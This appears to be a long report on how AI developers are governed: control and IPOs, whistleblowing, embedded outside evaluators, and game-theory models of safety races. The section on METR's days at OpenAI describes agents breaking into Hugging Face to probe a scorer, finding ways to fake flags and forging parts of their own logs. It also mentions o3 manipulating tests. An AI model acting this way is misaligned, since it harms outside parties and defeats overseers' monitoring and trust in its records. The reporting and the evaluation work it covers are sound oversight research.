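| Meta | Shareholders, mainly Zuckerberg | Management under Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | Management under Musk | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace |

A controlling founder could halt a model over investors' objections. Zuckerberg and Musk have more freedom to do this than Altman, who answers to a board he does not control. But nobody inside Zuckerberg's or Musk's companies can force them to do it. Their directors can advise caution, and those who insist on it may lose their seats.

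### What stock market listings changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $119.5 billion. SpaceX had gone public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, while OpenAI is still private.

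Since the listing, Anthropic's directors must still balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, but more people can now challenge how they do it. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance, while people who own no shares cannot, even if the company's decisions harm them.

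Outside shareholders will find it much harder to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the offer price, the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion. Even if only half its shares counted, a 10% holding would cost about $70 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so in practice enforcement depends on insiders.

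Going public made the arrangement more open. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's terms were still secret. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its filing.

The founders' special share protects them from being outvoted. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says it was meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. The seven technology companies also bought shares that carry almost no votes. The stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on board independence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that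 handles board nominations. She is also a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister.

Investors without votes can still apply pressure. A falling share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to discount its stock. Buyers do not seem to have minded so far, since the shares closed their second day at $88.91, above the $83 offer price. But Anthropic has not yet had to tell public shareholders that it missed a revenue target because a model was unsafe.

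Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards estimate what a 90-day delay would cost. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing. If it paid them evenly, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days, roughly equal to its third-quarter revenue. The company could afford this, because it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading, and would keep earning money from its existing models.

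Anthropic can therefore pay for a long delay, but its investors may not want one. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a message to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. An investor who believes this will see a long safety review as a threat to the business.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets were not the reason for the delay. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. While OpenAI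 stays private, it avoids the pressure of daily share-price movements. But its private investors also want a return, and because OpenAI hopes to list next year, it still has reason to show them fast growth.

### Internal audit

Large companies have a standard system, the "three lines of defence", for getting information to the board without relying on the chief executive. The first line is the teams that do the work, who manage its risks. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who set rules and check that teams follow them. The third is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board.

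OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line, since company leaders sit on it and it advises management. An auditor might instead, for example, pick 50 old security alerts at random and check how staff had handled them. If the sample had included the alert of 27 June, the board might have learned that staff had let the cybersecurity test continue. But auditors are still employees, and few know enough about AI to challenge a research team.

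### Reporting a concern

Confidential reporting gives directors another source of information. An employee can contact a hotline or a board member without going through a manager. It works less well in a small team, where the details of a complaint may reveal who made it.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have agreed not to. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from them. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

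In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism over risks, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public if those routes failed. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets.

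Companies have a reasonable objection to public warnings. An employee may have seen one alarming test but not the safeguards colleagues added later, and the company may be unable to reply without revealing confidential information. Both problems are good reasons to create the independent body the letter proposed, which could examine the evidence in private. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns, and California law now protects some AI whistleblowers.

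### Whether resignations change decisions

Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had left OpenAI by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It does not give their reasons, so they may not have left in protest. OpenAI still lost experienced people while it was dealing with Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

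Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest. In September he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

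Resignations have changed some company policies. The dispute over Kokotajlo's exit terms helped end OpenAI's restrictions on former employees. Examples of one person's resignation stopping a release are harder to find. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused some of its work in August. If he is right, the company responded to the threat of future departures. But this is an outsider's opinion, and the break-in gave OpenAI a strong reason to pause anyway.

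Threats to resign work best when many employees make them together and would be hard to replace. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave, and another employer was ready to hire them. Safety researchers are a small minority of the staff, and product teams can keep working for a while without them. Safety researchers may have more influence if they persuade colleagues in other teams to join them, as employees tried to do with a joint letter in July 2026.

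Departures can also weaken the next objection. Suppose eight people on a safety team of 20 oppose a release, and five of them resign when it goes ahead. Opponents then make up three of the remaining 15, or 20% of the team instead of 40%. If the company hires replacements who are comfortable with its decisions, the share falls further. The five who left can speak to the press and lawmakers, but they no longer see test results, and what they know goes out of date within months.

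Employees who object but stay keep access to the evidence and a chance to influence the next decision. But they also help build models they may consider dangerous, and their presence can reassure outsiders. Hubinger's statement suggests that a senior employee can disagree in public and keep their job, at least at Anthropic. Most of the people who spoke to Mills in November about unsafe internal models did so anonymously, which suggests that others are less confident that they could do the same.

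## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Employees know what happens inside a company but may lose their jobs for describing it. Outside evaluators can speak more freely, but they need the company to give them access. A careful developer has a reason to grant it, because its own report cannot easily prove its care to rivals, regulators and the public when a careless developer can publish one that is just as reassuring.

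An evaluator can help distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an evaluator would clear 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. If the evaluator clears a developer, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. This works only if the evaluator sees enough to catch a careless developer and is willing to say so.

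### What different reviews can see

Outsiders who test a model before release get it for a short time and see little of the company around it. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the ability to work independently for long periods, among other things. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had to rush its work on two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, but thought that more effort by testers could have brought out higher scores.

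More time would not solve the whole problem, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch trouble during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that concluded there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

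These reviewers can see some private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it received for an earlier review: five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the company still decides which evidence to collect and write up.

Embedded evaluators can look for evidence that nobody has written up. Depending on the terms of their access, they may read training records, monitoring logs and a model's raw reasoning, and ask staff what worries them.

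### METR's six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had some of this access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, when people had believed it was one or two. The 700 came from a group of roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

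The investigators also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded. Within hours of starting their message board, agents had found a way to generate flags without breaking in. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

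Some agents also learned to fake parts of their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained fakes, all of them small experiments. Developers that rely on logs to monitor their models could be misled by such fakes.

The public could not have discovered any of this independently because the evidence was in messages and reasoning stored on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI itself disclosed some of it at a security conference, and its own report drew partly on METR's work.

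OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It chose the dates they could cover, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI cooperated within those limits. It had originally planned two days on site with about 285 records that it had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set.

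The full set was too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, so one company's promise can apparently prompt a rival to make a similar one.

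Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace. Their access to tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish.

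OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gives four organisations different subjects:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
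- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for higher scores.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

The detailed terms for OpenAI's assessors come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

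| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, records and, for some assessors, staff |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's September commitment | Four months for Apollo's team of six, six weeks for Transluce |
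| Who pays | Donations fund METR, and Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Yes, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information, and METR can say whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |
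| Delay | METR published a major assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask for time before publication |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, because the access is voluntary | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI would have to agree to more |

OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

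The limits on Apollo's conversations with staff matter because staff often know where to look for problems. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also discourage employees from raising concerns quietly. An assessor who could read staff messages might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

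Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only for released models, so its public reports won't cover the models that outsiders know least about. However, it will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This will give the directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive.

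Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when assessors find that staff ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

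### What Anthropic removed

METR's access at Anthropic is much broader, but readers see only part of what it finds. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

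A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business refused to give the committee the full version, but accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

The published parts still contained new information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The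 public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Readers who accept METR's conclusions now rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is independent enough.

### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei made his commitment in September, he cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison holds in one respect, since someone who is there every week can follow a problem as it develops and notice when two departments give different answers.

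But a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. In the United States, examiners can demand a bank's records and question its officers. Regulators can fine the bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice and remove executives. METR has none of these powers. If Anthropic withheld a document, METR could complain publicly or leave. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

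Revoking the access would hurt Anthropic, because customers, employees and lawmakers would ask what it was hiding. The harm would be large while the arrangement is prominent, but it would shrink if public attention moved on or rivals ended their own programmes.

METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' findings about a particular bank are mostly confidential. Having legal powers also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

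### Dependence and skill

An evaluator who relies on a company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

Money is a smaller concern, because METR relies on donations and its standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Access is harder to replace, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, although they stood by their conclusions.

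Even modest reluctance would make a favourable verdict much less informative. In the earlier example, suppose this reluctance led the evaluator to clear 60% of careless developers instead of 20%. A favourable verdict would then raise the chance that a developer is careful only from 50% to 60%.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it broader access in October. But METR agreed with the report's conclusion, so the criticism did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would come if METR judged a valuable model unsafe and the company wanted to go ahead.

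The best argument for voluntary access is that a future regulator will need skills that few people outside the companies have. Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, but even inspectors with full legal powers could miss a problem if they didn't know which records to demand. At OpenAI, METR learned that its first set of records was incomplete and that AI systems made serious mistakes when they analysed the rest. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

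Voluntary programmes can also set bad precedents for regulation. OpenAI hopes its pilots will help establish best practices for the industry, and lawmakers might copy its approved contact lists. Transluce will provide a useful safeguard by publishing which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Lawmakers could use that record to decide which kinds of access companies should not be allowed to refuse.

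## How competition changes the incentive to be careful

Outside evaluators can report that a developer is careful, but the developer still needs a reason to be careful when care slows it down. Researchers study such reasons with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models of races between developers are useful for working out which changes would make it in a developer's interest to be careful. They can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do next, because they leave out most of what happens inside a real company.

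### Teams, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability.

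The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all precautions raises its score by at most 1. If µ is 10, the gaps in skill are usually larger than 1, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

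Suppose that *n* teams have the same safety level and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

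*s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose from being reckless. With ten teams, each expects to lose nine races out of ten, and its recklessness does no harm in the races it loses. More enmity between teams also reduces safety because it raises the gain from winning.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut safety to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At *e* = 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. For µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

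| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When µ and *e* are both low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

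Later work supports the result about the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer.

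*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers who race finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research speed for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

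Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the real race is, but better evidence of its causes. Developers in the model hurry because they want the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the harm from its own speed. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when the racing risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. The contest's share is much smaller if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the racing risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

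### A game with two firms

A smaller game makes it easier to see when a firm benefits from being careful. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The first to finish gains 100 unless there is a disaster, in which case it gains nothing and both firms lose *L*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster is 5% if the firm that finishes first was careful and 25% if it was fast.

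*L* is the firm's own loss. It can include the executives' wish not to hurt anyone, but it excludes harm to the public that the firm doesn't bear.

If both firms are careful, each gets 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05*L*, or 47.5 − 0.05*L*. If one is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 21%. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's expected payoff | *L* = 50 | *L* = 200 |
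|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 − 0.05*L* | 45 | 37.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 60 − 0.21*L* | 49.5 | 18 |
| Careful | Fast | 19 − 0.21*L* | 8.5 | −23 |
| Fast | Fast | 37.5 − 0.25*L* | 25 | −12.5 |

Against a careful rival, care pays if 47.5 − 0.05*L* is more than 60 − 0.21*L*, which means that *L* must exceed about 78. Against a fast rival, care pays if 19 − 0.21*L* is more than 37.5 − 0.25*L*, which means that *L* must exceed about 462. There are therefore three cases:

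- **Below about 78, haste always pays.** At *L* = 50 a firm gains by being fast whatever its rival does. Both end up with 25, although they could have had 45 each, and the chance of disaster is 25% instead of 5%.
- **Between about 78 and 462, each firm is careful only if it expects the other to be.** At *L* = 200 a firm that trusts its rival gets 37.5 from care and 18 from haste. A firm that expects a fast rival loses 23 by being careful and only 12.5 by being fast.
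- **Above about 462, care always pays.** Each firm fears a disaster so much that it would rather lose the race than add to the risk.

When more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in July 2026, Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is what game theorists call the case below 78. The employees' complaint that no company can slow down alone would fit the middle case equally well, but there, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, firms that trust each other have no reason to cheat.

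The game also suggests that a firm might stay in a race it expects to lose money on because quitting could lose it more. At *L* = 200, two fast firms each expect to lose 12.5, but a firm that quit while its rival stayed fast would expect to lose 50, since a disaster would still hurt it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same pattern in larger markets, where firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing." The argument weakens if the rival would become careful once it was alone. The rival would then cause a disaster only 5% of the time, and the firm that quit would expect to lose 10, slightly less than by racing.

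Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five things that make cooperation more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they meant that firms maintain an acceptable level of safety, not that they stop competing on products. Four of their factors are payoffs in the game and the other is trust:

| Factor | Meaning | In the game at *L* = 200 |
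|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to be careful | Care pays if the firm puts the chance of a careful rival above 35% |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 37.5 each |
| Low exposure | A careful firm loses little if its rival is fast | −23 |
| Low advantage | A fast firm gains little from a careful rival | 18 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are fast | −12.5 each |

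The 35% comes from comparing two mistakes. Being fast against a careful rival lowers a firm's payoff by 19.5 (37.5 − 18), and being careful against a fast one lowers it by 10.5 (23 − 12.5). The expected losses are equal when the chance of a careful rival is 10.5/(10.5 + 19.5), or 35%. A firm can therefore choose care even if it thinks its rival is somewhat more likely to be fast than careful.

Askell and colleagues point out that a firm that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and that distrust spreads in the same way. They also expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because a small increase in speed is more likely to decide a close race.

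### Three ways to make care pay

Governments and firms could raise *L*, verify what rivals are doing, or make finishing first less valuable. Each remedy helps in different circumstances.

Raising the firm's own loss, for example by making it legally liable for harm, is the only one of the three that can make care worthwhile however little the firm trusts its rival, without changing the race itself. A smaller increase still reduces how much trust is needed. At *L* = 100, a firm must be about 81% sure that its rival will be careful before care is worthwhile, while at *L* = 300 it need only be about 15% sure. Askell and colleagues think drug companies stay careful, even though they also want to reach the market first, because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize them for failures.

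But a loss of 462 is more than four times the prize. A company can't pay more than it has, so once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt it, increasing the penalty adds no deterrence. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, unless executives also fear the disaster itself.

Verification works in the middle case, where each firm would be careful if it were sure its rival would be too. At *L* = 50 verification alone does nothing, because a firm that knows its rival is careful can get 49.5 by hurrying but only 45 by being careful. The firms would also need a penalty of more than 4.5 for breaking the agreement. Gan finds that auditing developers' safety does not slow the race if each developer still gains as much from speed as before. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller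 reduction than a common limit on speed would bring.

This appears to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes races more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn about each other's capabilities and then choose their level of safety once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses.

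Fudenberg and Koh also find three cases, depending on the level of danger. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium (no firm would want to stop alone), but lasting restraint is not. If the danger is high, the reverse is true. In between, either can happen. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and when firms are more patient about profits.

Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal models. Their result is more relevant to a long race, because developers can respond to one another for months or years. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues still applies near the end, when a leader learns that a rival is close behind and neither has time to respond again.

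Firms could also reduce the gain from being first. Suppose the winner gets 75 and the loser 25 when no disaster occurs. The two dividing lines fall from 78 and 462 to about 14 and 206. At *L* = 50, a firm facing a careful rival now gets 45 from care and about 39 from haste, so an agreement that would have collapsed can hold. A promise by firms to share very large profits would have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise, building on the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

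A small advantage for the first firm to release can have a large effect on timing. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two firms whose models get better and safer with longer development. With a discount rate of 10% a year and a model that reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one year, Qi's equations imply that a firm without rivals would release after about 2.4 years. If the first of two firms to release gets 60% of the market, the release comes after about 0.7 years, and if it gets 80%, after about ten weeks. The effect is this large partly because Qi assumes that the order of release fixes each firm's market share permanently, whereas real customers can switch to a better model later.

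Sharing discoveries would also reduce the gain from racing. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan's developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals and criminals. Mergers would leave fewer companies in the race but concentrate power in those that remained.

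### What the game leaves out

The firms in the game choose once, while real developers release a new model every few months. Suppose the firms run a series of races at *L* = 50, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, after which both go fast in every race. A firm that cheats by going fast first gains 4.5 once and loses 20 in every later race. Staying careful is then worthwhile if the chance of another race is above about 18%. This holds only if firms notice cheating and no single race is decisive. If one company could use its AI to pull permanently ahead, the threat of retaliation in the next race would do little to deter cheating.

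People in a laboratory seem to respond to each other's moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

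The researchers found the effects of opponents and race position in an exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed, so the effects need to be replicated. The participants were also not running companies, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that raising *L* would work as smoothly on people as it does in the equations.

Reputation gives firms another reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which an unsafe team may be found out, and then nobody uses its products for that round. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as its only rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%, so a one-in-six chance of exposure would cancel its extra revenue in that round. It might still skip precautions to save money or to win the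 final prize.

Customers who value safety would improve a careful firm's odds of winning. If they raised its chance against a fast firm from 20% to 40%, being careful would be the better choice in the two-firm game for any value of *L*. But most customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system, as Askell and colleagues note. They can wait to see which products fail, though that is a poor way to learn about irreversible disasters.

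Being first may also matter less in practice than in the game. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues, who deliberately analysed a pessimistic case, acknowledge that these benefits sometimes outweigh an early start.

A firm that underestimates the risk can start a race that both firms would otherwise have avoided. Suppose that *L* is 200 but one firm believes haste leads to disaster only 10% of the time. Against a careful rival it expects 54 from haste and 37.5 from care, so it hurries. The rival, which knows the true figure, expects this and hurries too, because it would lose 23 by being careful and only 12.5 by being fast. Penalties will not deter the overconfident firm if it doesn't expect to pay them.

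### The "race to the top"

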